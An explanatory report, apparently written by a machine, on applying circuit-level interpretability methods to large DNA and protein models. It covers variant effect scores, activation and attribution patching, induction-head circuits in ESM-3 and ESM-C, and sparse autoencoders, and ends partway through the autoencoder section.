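# Circuit-level mechanistic analysis of large genomic sequence models: how far current methods scale

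## What does a genomic model predict, and what would a circuit explain?

Genomic sequence models are neural networks that take a stretch of DNA and predict either its letters or the results of laboratory measurements on it. Researchers use them to estimate which genetic variants damage a gene, to annotate new genomes and to design sequences. The largest have tens of billions of parameters, which are numbers set by training rather than by hand. Mechanistic interpretability studies neural networks through their internal parts. Within that field, circuit-level analysis looks for the components and connections that produce one behaviour of a model, such as a low score for a particular variant. Most of its methods come from work on text models. Whether they carry over to large DNA models depends partly on what those models predict and what is inside them.

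### Genes, splice sites and motifs

DNA has two strands, each a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, the bases A, C, G and T. A always pairs with T and C with G, so each strand determines the other. Every sequence therefore has a reverse complement, which is the same stretch read from the opposite strand. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, of which 2% code for proteins (Kohli and Avsec, 2026, *AlphaGenome Atlas*).

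To use a gene, the cell copies it into RNA. For most human protein-coding genes, it then splices the RNA by cutting out segments called introns and joining the exons on either side. The boundaries between exons and introns are called splice sites. Nearly every human intron begins with GT and ends with AG, but each pair also occurs by chance at about one in sixteen positions in the genome. The splicing machinery, and any model that predicts splicing, must therefore rely on the surrounding bases too.

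The cell reads the coding part of the joined exons in codons, groups of three bases that each specify one amino acid of the protein. Three codons, TAA, TAG and TGA, are stop codons, which normally signal the end of the protein. A premature stop codon cuts the protein short, and losing a single base shifts the reading frame for everything after it. Many changes to the third base of a codon do not change the protein.

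A motif is a short DNA pattern that a protein or the splicing machinery recognises. Some motifs are binding sites for transcription factors, proteins that increase or decrease gene activity. Changing a few bases can create or destroy a binding site. The Decoder article *Deepmind's AlphaGenome predicts how small DNA changes affect genes* describes a leukaemia mutation that creates a binding site for the protein MYB and so activates a nearby cancer gene.

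### Models that predict bases and models that predict measurements

A DNA language model learns to predict bases from other bases, with no labels for genes or diseases. Evo 2, HyenaDNA and GENERator read the sequence from left to right and predict what comes next. Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 are trained to predict hidden positions from the sequence on both sides. Evo 2, by Arc Institute and its partners, is the largest of the five. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the 40-billion-parameter version on 9.3 trillion bases from all domains of life, and the 7-billion version on 2.4 trillion (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). Arc has since released a 20-billion version that, according to its repository page, *Evo 2*, performs as well as the largest model and runs twice as fast.

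Borzoi and AlphaGenome instead train on pieces of the genome paired with laboratory measurements of how much RNA the cells made, how open the DNA was and which proteins bound to it. Google DeepMind introduced the first AlphaGenome in 2025 and released AlphaGenome 2 on 11 November 2026 (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaGenome 2*). Besides the DNA, the new model receives a condition that specifies a tissue, cell type or cell state (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*). This condition modulates the network from its earliest layers onwards. A circuit in AlphaGenome 2 would therefore be specific to a combination of sequence and cell type, since the same DNA leads to different predictions in a neuron and in a liver cell.

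| Model | Predicts | Parameters | Unit of input | Longest input, in bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | next base | 6.5 billion or 40.3 billion | single base | about 1 million |
| GENERator | next token | 1.2 billion | six bases | about 98,000 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | hidden tokens | 500 million or 2.5 billion | six bases | about 6,000 |
| DNABERT-2 | hidden tokens | 117 million | variable length | no fixed limit |
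| HyenaDNA | next base | up to about 7 million | single base | about 1 million |
| Borzoi | measured activity | about 186 million | single base | about 524,000 |
| AlphaGenome | measured activity | about 450 million | single base | about 1 million |

AlphaGenome 2 keeps the one-million-base input and a similar overall design. The figure for the first AlphaGenome comes from an independent write-up, *AlphaGenome Evolution*.

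The choice of input unit, or token, can affect both how well a DNA model performs and how easily its computation can be traced. DNABERT-2 uses a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, built by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbours. Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026), in *DNA Language Models*, gave such tokens to two small convolutional networks that had previously read single bases. On splice-site detection, one network's score fell from 86 to 23 and the other's from 85 to 66, on a correlation scale that runs to 100. DNABERT-2 itself reached 85 with the same tokens, so a larger attention-based model can perform well with them. Its computation is still harder to trace, because changing a single base can move the token boundaries around it, and then the reference and the variant no longer line up position by position. Evo 2 avoids this problem, at least for substitutions, by reading single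 bases.

### The variant effect score

Researchers turn a language model into a judge of variants by comparing two probabilities. A left-to-right model gives a whole sequence $s$ of length $n$ the log-probability

$$\log P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}),$$

and the variant effect score is

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{variant sequence}) - \log P(\text{reference sequence}).$$

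A negative score means that the model assigns the variant a lower probability than the reference. For models that fill in gaps, researchers compute a substitute for $P$ by hiding one position at a time and adding up the log-probabilities.

Take an invented case. An exon has just ended, and the intron begins with GTAA. The variant replaces the G with an A. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities, each given everything to the left:

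| Position | Reference base | Probability | Variant base | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | 0.90 | A | 0.04 |
| 2 | T | 0.95 | T | 0.30 |
| 3 | A | 0.60 | A | 0.30 |
| 4 | A | 0.70 | A | 0.35 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.359 for the reference and 0.00126 for the variant. The score, in natural logarithms, is ln(0.00126 / 0.359) = −5.65, which makes the variant about 285 times less probable. The changed base contributes −3.11, and the unchanged bases after it contribute the other −2.54. Without the G, an intron is no longer likely under the model, so the model gives the intron's next bases lower probabilities too. Bases to the left contribute nothing, because a left-to-right model predicts them before it reaches the variant. An explanation of the score therefore has to cover a sum over many predictions, not just the one at the variant.

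With Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues compute the score over a window of 8,192 bases around the variant, less than 1% of the longest input the model accepts. The formula has no term for disease. Improbability serves as a proxy for harm because natural selection tends to remove harmful changes, making them rare in the genomes the model trained on. For Borzoi and AlphaGenome, the score is a difference between predicted measurements, such as the amount of RNA from a gene.

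### How good the scores are

A model's score is worth explaining only if it works. Brixi and colleagues tested Evo 2's score on BRCA1, a gene in which damaging variants raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. An earlier experiment had found that, of 3,893 single-base variants, 823 destroyed the gene's function and 3,070 left it fully or partly working. Evo 2's training data included no variant labels and only one human genome, the reference, but its score separated the two groups better than any competing method, both on the noncoding variants and on all variants together.

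The same team also trained a small classifier on Evo 2's internal vectors at block 20 of 50, using labelled BRCA1 variants. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 on variants held back from training. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen harmful variant above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 0.95 measures the classifier's performance, not that of the variant effect score. It shows that the vectors contain a good deal of information about harm, but the computation behind the score may use only part of it.

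Results on other genes and databases are more mixed. On ClinVar, a database of expert-classified human variants, the two Evo 2 models came fourth and fifth for single-base changes in coding DNA, behind three specialised methods. They came first for noncoding variants and for coding insertions and deletions. They also had the best scores without task-specific training on SpliceVarDB, a collection of variants tested in the laboratory for their effect on splicing. In *Beyond the Black Box*, the 7-billion-parameter model did less well on ACVRL1, a gene involved in an inherited blood-vessel disorder. Its AUROC was 0.797 over 309 variants, but only 13 of them were benign, so the uncertainty is wide (0.656 to 0.921). On 39 variants that several methods could all score, its AUROC was 0.708, against 0.935 for AlphaMissense, a specialised predictor of protein damage. The review *Advancing bioinformatics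 with language models* also concludes that methods with explicit evolutionary comparisons often do better on rare or cell-type-specific variants.

Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* cites a test by Jiang and others across domesticated species, in which Evo 2 reached an AUROC of 0.921. The AUROC dropped to 0.844 in comparisons between variants of the same type. Some of the success therefore comes from telling types apart, for example a premature stop codon from a change that leaves the protein intact. A fairly simple mechanism could do that, but ranking variants within a type probably needs a more complicated one.

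Some of Evo 2's behaviour is regular enough to be a natural target for circuit analysis. Brixi and colleagues mutated every base around the start of about a thousand genes in each of 36 species (fewer in one species). Mutations inside the start codon sharply lowered the probability the model assigned to the sequence. After the start codon, the effects followed a three-base pattern, with weaker effects at the third base of each codon. The model had learned the genetic code's reading frame from raw sequence. By contrast, its scores for proteins of viruses that infect humans showed no correlation with measured fitness. The developers had deliberately excluded these viruses from the training data.

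### What is inside the network

Evo 2's 7-billion version first turns every base into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Then 32 layers update the vectors in turn. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It reads it and adds something to it:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell).$$

The running vector $x_\ell$ at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next base. Since every layer only adds to the residual stream, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and later contributions, and we can trace each contribution to the component that produced it.

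Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At position $i$, it computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights depend on the content of both positions and sum to one. The head then adds $\sum_j a_{ij} W x_j$ to the stream, where $W$ is a fixed matrix learned in training. At a possible splice site, for example, a head could put most of its weight on the place where the exon began and bring over a signal that an exon is open. Most of Evo 2's layers are Hyena layers, which move information by gated convolution instead of attention. An MLP, or feed-forward layer, works at one position at a time and combines the information there. For example, it can respond only when there is a GT at that position and an exon is open.

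Single neurons, the individual numbers inside a layer, mostly don't correspond to concepts such as "an exon is open", because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A network has more properties to represent than it has neurons, and these properties can share neurons because most of them are absent at most positions.

For example, two neurons can represent three properties if each property adds one of the vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in evenly spaced directions in a plane. Every property changes the first neuron's value, so that value alone doesn't always identify which property is present. But a reading along the first vector's direction gives 1 when only the first property is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is, so a threshold at zero is enough to detect the first property. The scheme works well for properties that rarely coincide,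 but it fails if all three occur together, because the vectors cancel.

A feature is a direction that responds to a single recognisable property of the input. Interpretability researchers therefore work with features more often than with neurons, and need a separate method to find the features. Brixi and colleagues used a dictionary of 32,768 features for Evo 2's 4,096-number stream.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces a chosen behaviour. The components may be heads, layers or features. To test whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour, researchers copy activations between runs (patching) and measure how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit is intact (faithfulness).

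### Three answers to the same question

A geneticist might ask why the invented variant's score of −5.65 is so low. One answer is a list of the input bases that mattered. Mutating each neighbouring base in turn, or using gradients for the same purpose, produces a map in which the GT, the bases on either side of it and perhaps the start of the exon stand out. The map shows which bases the model is sensitive to, but not how the model gets from those bases to the score.

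Another answer is to name the concepts that were active inside the model. For example, a feature for "exon ends here" might be active on the reference sequence but not on the variant. This is closer to how a biologist would explain the prediction, but it may still mislead. A feature can be active without affecting the output, so its turning off may accompany the change in prediction without causing it. Even when the feature does affect the output, naming it doesn't explain how the network computed it.

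A circuit explanation gives the chain of computations. For example, an early layer might detect the GT and its neighbours, and an attention head might bring over the signal that an exon began 120 bases earlier. An MLP would then combine the two into a signal that the exon ends here, which later layers would use to raise the probability of bases typical of introns. With the variant, the early layer would no longer detect the GT, and the later steps that depend on it would fail.

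The difference matters in practice because the same map of bases and the same active features can fit more than one chain. The network might have combined a motif with information about the gene's structure, as above, or it might have matched the whole stretch to a conserved sequence learned from hundreds of related species. Both chains produce a low score for this variant, but only the first would still work on a gene without close relatives in the training data. Someone deciding when to trust the score therefore needs to know which chain the network used.

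Evo 2's handling of the ciliate genetic code is an example of this gap. In ciliates, a group of microbes, only TGA means "stop", while TAA and TAG code for an amino acid. Brixi and colleagues inserted seven different codons into genes from five species and varied how much surrounding DNA the 7-billion-parameter model could read, from 100 bases to 8,192. The model treated the right codons as stops for the ciliate code, but it needed between 4,000 and 8,000 bases of context to do so. The evidence for which code applies must therefore be spread over a long stretch of sequence, so a map of important bases would be diffuse too. The model may well have a feature for "ciliate DNA", but a circuit would have to show how the network gathers that evidence, carries it thousands of bases to the inserted codon, and reverses the effect of a TAA there.

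## How is a prediction traced to attention heads and layers?

Activation patching is the standard experiment for finding which parts of a network produced a prediction. It consists of copying an internal activation from one run into another. It has mostly been used on text models, but it can be used on DNA models too, because it needs only a pair of sequences that the model treats differently and access to the model's internal activations.

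### Swapping one activation

A patching experiment begins with the choice of a behaviour to explain, a counterfactual sequence on which that behaviour disappears or changes, and a number that measures it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the rest into three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original sequence and store the activations of the components under study.
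2. Run it on the counterfactual sequence and record the output.
3. Run it on the counterfactual sequence again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value. The later layers then compute from the altered value.

The experimenter repeats the third run for every head or layer of interest.

Take an invented splice site. In the original sequence an exon ends and the intron begins with GT. In the counterfactual, one substitution has turned the GT into AT. The measure is the total log-probability that a left-to-right model gives to the next 100 bases, which are the same in both sequences. Suppose it is −120 after the intact site and −123 after the broken one. Copying one attention head's output from the intact run into the broken run gives −121. The recovery is

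$$\frac{-121-(-123)}{-120-(-123)} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The head's output therefore carries much of what the later layers lose when the GT breaks. Recoveries from different heads need not add up to 1, so two thirds is not the head's share of the total effect. For example, if a second head passes on the first one's output, patching either head might restore two thirds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a single recovery can also fall below 0 or above 1, because a patch can push the output the wrong way or overshoot.

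The swap can also go the other way, from the broken run into the intact one. Copying into the broken run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying into the intact run tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to show why the two tests can disagree. Suppose a late component favours intron-like bases only when one head signals a GT and another signals an open exon, and the counterfactual removes both signals. Restoring only one head does nothing because the other signal is still missing, but breaking either head in the intact run destroys the behaviour. If either signal were enough by itself, restoring one head would bring the behaviour back and breaking one would change nothing.

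In text models, "backup" heads partly take over when researchers disable certain other heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. An important head can therefore look unimportant when researchers disable it alone.

High recovery in a late layer is also weak evidence about earlier steps, because the stored activation already reflects everything the earlier layers did in the intact run. Researchers use path patching to separate a direct effect from one that passes through another component. They feed the swapped activation to only one later component and leave the inputs to the others unchanged.

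Patching can also miss components because of the output measure. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small, a text model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Two heads are known to lower the model's score for the right answer. Patching detected only one of them when the measure was probability, because the counterfactual had already pushed the probability of "Mary" so close to zero that it could barely fall further. It detected both when the measure was the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Log-probabilities, used in the splice example, also have no lower limit.

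### The counterfactual sets the question

Patching can find only components whose activations differ between the two sequences. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the parts that handle the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian locates the parts that represent its language. The splice site allows similar choices:

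| Counterfactual | What stays the same | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| GT changed to AT | the exon and the rest of the intron | components that respond to the splice site |
| start of the exon destroyed by substitutions | the GT and the bases around it | components that carry the signal that an exon is open |
| third codon bases changed, protein unchanged | the splice sites and the protein | components that recognise this exact stretch of DNA |

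The last two rows could help distinguish a mechanism that combines a motif with the gene's structure from one that matches a memorised conserved sequence.

Comparing reference and variant runs also can't trace the changed base's own contribution to the variant effect score (−3.11 of the −5.65 in the earlier example). A left-to-right model predicts that base before reading it, so the activations behind the prediction are identical in the two runs and swapping them has no effect. To trace this contribution, an experimenter would have to alter the sequence to the left of the variant and measure how the model's preference for G over A at the site changes.

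Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 small that the choice of counterfactual can greatly affect which heads patching finds. Three heads are known to copy the right name into the answer. Patching found only one of them when the counterfactual changed the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when the counterfactual changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

They also compared realistic replacements with random noise added to the input. On normal sentences, the three name-copying heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. Under noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other, which suggests that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. Swapping one name for the other kept the heads' normal pattern, with the roles reversed. For DNA, the equivalent of a realistic replacement is a substitution that leaves a plausible sequence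 of the same length. An insertion or deletion shifts every later base, so the stored activations no longer line up.

Ablation overwrites an activation with zeros or an average, so it needs no counterfactual, but it removes all the information the component carries. A head that only encodes which species the DNA comes from could look like part of the splicing mechanism, because ablating it makes the model worse at predicting every base.

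### Estimating every swap at once

Patching takes one run of the model per component. Evo 2's 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, so patching each layer separately at each of 8,192 positions would take 262,144 runs for one variant. Patching individual heads or neurons would take more. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 70-billion-parameter text model and an input of 1,024 tokens.

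Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Let $M(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one component's activation $a$ in the broken run, and let $\delta$ be the activation in the intact run minus $a$. Patching measures $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. A Taylor expansion gives

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \delta \cdot \nabla M(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ holds, for each number in the activation, the rate at which the output changes as that number changes. The matrix $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

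$$\text{estimated effect} = \text{(difference in activation)} \cdot \text{(gradient of the output)}.$$

One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradients for all components at once. The differences come from one forward pass on each of the two sequences, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for the whole network.

Suppose the head's output in the splice example were just two numbers. From the broken run to the intact run, they change by 0.5 and −1.0, and their gradients are 2.0 and −0.5. The estimate is 0.5 × 2.0 + (−1.0) × (−0.5) = 1.5. The real patch raised the log-probability by 2, so the estimate is 25% too low.

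The error arises because the gradient describes the slope only at the starting point. If the output responds in a curve, the slope there may be a poor guide to the whole change, and if it is flat there the estimate is zero. The integrated-gradients version takes the slope at several points along the way and averages:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \delta \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla M\!\left(a + \tfrac{k}{m}\,\delta\right).$$

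If the product of difference and gradient were 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.0 at five points, the average would be 2.0, which matches the effect of the real patch.

Doing this separately for every component is slow, so *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) blends the two inputs instead. In the splice example, the model would receive a vector at the changed position that is one fifth G and four fifths A, then two fifths G and three fifths A, and so on. Five such steps cover all components at once. But all activations change together, so the average no longer converges exactly to the effect of patching one component.

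### Where the estimate fails

Gradient-based estimates can be inaccurate for attention. When a single attention score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. A small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). For example, if the score for a weight of 0.001 rises by 6.9, the weight climbs to 0.5, but a linear estimate from the starting slope predicts only 0.008. A head that switches its attention to a splice site in this way could therefore rank near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues solve this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for what comes after them, which adds less compute than two forward passes.

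They also found that opposing effects can hide a component. Suppose a head raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through a later layer, for a true total of 0.5. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 5%, the estimated total falls to 0.025. To break up the cancellation, they repeat the backward pass with a different layer's gradient switched off each time.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to the network after the patched component, rather than to the component itself. They tested 14 combinations of text model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the true effects. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate.

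The correction adds the second-order term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, which takes one more backward pass, and can split the change into smaller steps. With five steps, the error in Llama-3.1-8B on sentences like the one about John and Mary fell from 20% to 3.5%. The correction helped much less on factual recall, where errors of 32% to 64% remained across five models. Integrated gradients computed head by head were about as accurate as the correction on smaller models, but at 8 billion parameters they would have needed about 25 days of GPU time per task.

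For these reasons, Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a first screen and check the top candidates by real patching. This removes false alarms, but may miss components that the estimates rank too low. Sometimes the estimates are too inaccurate even for screening. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how text models balance parentheses, gradient estimates for connections gave no reasonably faithful circuits, and the researchers returned to real patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) also reports that estimates matched real patching scores weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as they should be.

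All these error rates come from text models built on attention. Evo 2's Hyena layers are another reason for caution, because they multiply signals computed from the same residual stream. If a patch raises two such signals from 1 to 2, their product rises by 3, from 1 to 4, but the gradient estimate of that change is 2.

### From a ranking to a circuit

Once every component has a score, researchers build a circuit by keeping those with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. They then test the set as a whole. They run the model on the original sequence, replace every activation outside the circuit with its value from the counterfactual run, and measure the output. If $m$ is the result, $b$ the full model's output on the original and $b'$ its output on the counterfactual, faithfulness is

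$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

In the splice example, a circuit that gives −120.4 has a faithfulness of 2.6/3, or 0.87. The formula looks like the one for recovery, but the test is stricter because the components outside the circuit stay fixed at their counterfactual values. When an experimenter patches a single head to measure recovery, all the later components can respond to the change.

By convention, many studies accept a circuit at 85% faithfulness, though *Failure by Interference* uses 90%. A circuit can score above 100% if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. High faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a circuit is complete, and how far it shows that the circuit is correct is a separate question.

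Hanna and colleagues used this test to compare the scoring methods on six language tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections between components. Circuits from integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. On subject–verb agreement, the plain method's circuits preserved nothing until they included 1,000 connections. On the task with John and Mary, however, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while real patching quickly passed 0.8. Integrated gradients did not consistently estimate individual effects more accurately, but they were better at ranking the few connections that matter most.

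### Repeats and induction heads

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are among the best-understood circuits in text models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as one that predicts B when the input contains A followed by B, and later A again. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers of attention. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of B also records that A came before it. In the later layer, the induction head at the second A attends to the position with that record and copies B from it.

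A DNA model could also use induction heads to complete repeated sequence, although with only four bases they would have to match more than one preceding letter. Breslow, Mishra and Revsine (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, show that Evo 2 infers patterns from its input and that its accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples. Induction heads could produce this behaviour, but so might the model's Hyena layers, and these results don't distinguish between them.

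*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account for protein models. It traces how ESM-3, with 1.4 billion parameters, and ESM-C, with 600 million, complete repeats in amino-acid sequences. Both models read amino acids rather than DNA, predict hidden positions from the sequence on both sides, and use attention rather than Hyena layers. The results show that circuit-level methods can work on biological sequences, but they don't show how a DNA model makes its predictions.

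Repeats are common in proteins because evolution often duplicates a segment, after which the two copies drift apart. Pomerants and colleagues gave the models sequences with exactly two copies of a segment, hid one amino acid in one copy and asked for it back. There were three tasks:

- **Synthetic repeats:** 200 random amino acids containing two identical segments of 10 to 30.
- **Identical repeats:** natural proteins with two identical copies.
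- **Approximate repeats:** natural proteins whose copies differ at up to half of their positions. The hidden amino acid is the same in both copies but sits next to a difference.

ESM-3 got 99.8%, 99.0% and 79.0% of the hidden amino acids right, and ESM-C did about as well.

The circuit analysis explains only how the models complete repeats that they handle well. For the synthetic and identical tasks, the researchers kept only sequences on which the model made no mistakes. For approximate repeats, they required an accuracy above 80%. In every task, the counterfactual also had to change the model's prediction. They left out repeats with insertions or deletions, on which the models were right less than half the time.

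For the counterfactual, the researchers replaced every amino acid in the other copy with its most likely substitute according to BLOSUM62, a standard table of how readily amino acids replace one another in evolution. The result is chemically similar to the original but no longer has the amino acid the model needs to copy at the matching position. Replacing every amino acid changes both how well the copies align and which amino acid is at that position, so patching with this counterfactual can find components involved in either but cannot separate them. Changing only the matching amino acid would come closer to isolating the copying step.

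The team also tried shuffling the copy, masking it and using unlikely substitutes. All of these recovered a shared core of components, and the BLOSUM62 version gave the smallest circuits. Shuffling recovered 83% of the neurons originally identified.

Pomerants and colleagues scored every attention head and MLP using attribution patching with five-step integrated gradients, and averaged the scores over 500 pairs of sequences. They tested the circuits on 500 other sequences and repeated the process five times with new samples. In ESM-3, about 14% of components were enough to exceed 85% faithfulness on synthetic and identical repeats, and about 17% on approximate repeats. The circuit for approximate repeats also worked on the other two tasks, with faithfulness above 100%, but the circuits for exact repeats did not fully work on approximate ones. The model therefore seems to use a common mechanism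 for all three tasks and additional components when the copies differ.

The 17% figure understates the circuit's size. On average, the circuit contains 158 attention heads and 46 MLPs, which is nearly all of the MLPs, and each MLP holds thousands of neurons. The team therefore ranked the neurons too, and found that keeping about 3% per layer preserved roughly 80% of the behaviour. Because circuits vary somewhat between samples, they interpreted only components that appeared in at least four of the five runs. This left 3,394 neurons and 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 heads.

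The researchers then grouped the heads by what they attend to. In ESM-3, 99 attend to positions a fixed distance away, 43 favour particular amino acids, and seven are induction heads, which attend from one copy of a repeat to the matching position in the other. They also listed properties such as "positively charged" or "inside a repeat" and matched each neuron to the property it tracked best. Many neurons responded to a single amino acid or to groups that BLOSUM62 treats as interchangeable.

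Together, the results suggest a mechanism in three stages:

1. **Early layers build context.** Fixed-distance heads gather the neighbouring amino acids, and neurons encode which amino acids are chemically similar. This would allow the model to match two copies that are not identical.
2. **Middle layers copy the answer.** The induction heads attend from the hidden position to its counterpart and copy the amino acid there. They are the first components to raise the score of the right answer. Neurons that respond to repeats tend to work against it in these layers.
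3. **Late layers refine the prediction.** MLPs adjust the scores of the candidate amino acids, with a small contribution from the heads that favour particular ones.

The estimated effects of the groups on one another fit this order. In ESM-3, the input strongly affects the fixed-distance heads but has hardly any direct effect on the induction heads, which therefore depend on earlier processing. The induction heads affect the output about 16 times as strongly as the fixed-distance heads do. The evidence for the individual roles is less direct than the evidence for the circuit as a whole, because the faithfulness test directly intervenes on all the components together, while the roles are based on attention patterns, gradient estimates and a list of properties that the researchers chose in advance.

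ESM-C works in much the same way, with some differences in size and detail:

| | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on approximate repeats | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| Share of components in the circuit | about 17% | about 25% |
| Heads kept for analysis | 149 of 1,152 | 102 of 648 |
| Fixed-distance, amino-acid and induction heads | 99, 43 and 7 | 62, 28 and 12 |
| Neurons needed per layer | about 3% | about 7% |

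ESM-3's circuit includes neurons for amino acids that disrupt helices, a common structural element of proteins, but ESM-C's circuit has none. Pomerants and colleagues suggest that ESM-3 developed these neurons through its additional training on protein structure and function. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. In the last layer, the MLP lowers the model's confidence in the right answer in ESM-3 but raises it in ESM-C.

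ESM-3 was right only 45% of the time on repeats of at most ten amino acids that differed at 25% to 50% of their positions, compared with 96% for repeats longer than 25. To test whether the mechanism itself was failing, the researchers took identical repeats and gradually mutated one copy, leaving the answer in place. The estimated contribution of the induction heads stayed high at first, then fell sharply at 30% to 40% substitutions for repeats of length 10 and at 75% to 80% for length 30. The circuit therefore helps explain errors that the researchers did not use to find it.

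### How a small model starts a protein

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, studied a much simpler prediction in a much smaller protein model, ESM2-8M, which has six layers and 8 million parameters. Cells begin almost every protein with the amino acid methionine, although they often remove it later. When the researchers hid the first amino acid, the model ranked methionine first for 57 of 63 test sequences, including shuffled and random ones. It also predicted methionine for most of 500 natural proteins that start with a different amino acid.

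To find the source of this prediction, they patched activations between two runs on the same protein, one with the first position hidden and one with a later position hidden. Swapping the activations at the special start token, which the model places before every sequence, had little effect. Swapping the output of the last attention layer at the hidden position fully restored the methionine prediction. One head in that layer produced most of the effect. It attends almost only to the start token and copies from it a signal that favours methionine.

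The start token is always present, so something must direct the head to it at the first position but not at others. An attention head compares a query, computed at the position that receives information, with a key at each position that might send it. Copying the head's complete query from a run with the first position hidden into one with a later position hidden made methionine the top prediction in 93% of cases. The patch looks less complete when measured by the gap between methionine's logit and that of its strongest rival. This gap was 3.73 with the first position hidden, −2.10 with a later one hidden and 1.99 after the patch, a recovery of 70%.

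Earlier heads prepare the query, and the parts depend strongly on one another. The model predicted methionine in 5% of cases when the last-layer head was the only active attention head, in 50% when only one particular first-layer head was active, and in 100% when both were active and connected. Which components were necessary also depended on the type of ablation. Two heads formed the core of the circuit when Jedryszek and Crook zeroed components only at the hidden position. Zeroing components at every position made several early MLPs necessary too, because these build up the information at the start token.

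The methionine signal is roughly constant, and other signals can outweigh it. When the researchers placed a growing chain of alanine, another amino acid, after the hidden position, methionine's logit barely moved, but alanine's rose and overtook it after nine or ten repeats. The same competition stops the full model from predicting methionine in the rest of the protein. The isolated circuit predicted methionine at the first position every time, but also at 41% of the later positions tested, where the full model never did. Testing the circuit's faithfulness only on first positions would not have revealed this difference.

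## Which features have been found in DNA models, and does the model use them?

The protein circuits consist of attention heads and neurons, which researchers can list and patch. Features are harder to find because the weights don't show which directions correspond to them. In DNA models, researchers have mostly searched for features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks trained on the model's activations.

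### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$, converts it into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Training sets the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ so that $\hat{x}$ comes as close as possible to $x$. Each column $d_j$ of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of these directions:

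$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_j f_j d_j.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the activations to zero, so the SAE has to learn to rebuild each input from only a few directions. Without this restriction, it could rebuild $x$ perfectly from thousands of meaningless directions. Researchers hope that the directions learned under this restriction match the properties the model itself represents, but the training objective does not guarantee it.

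In the earlier example, two neurons represent three properties by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Given the vector (1, 0), an SAE that has learned these directions for both encoding and decoding computes the activations 1, −0.5 and −0.5 before applying $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ keeps only the largest, the activations become (1, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. The SAE has replaced two ambiguous neuron values with one active entry out of three.

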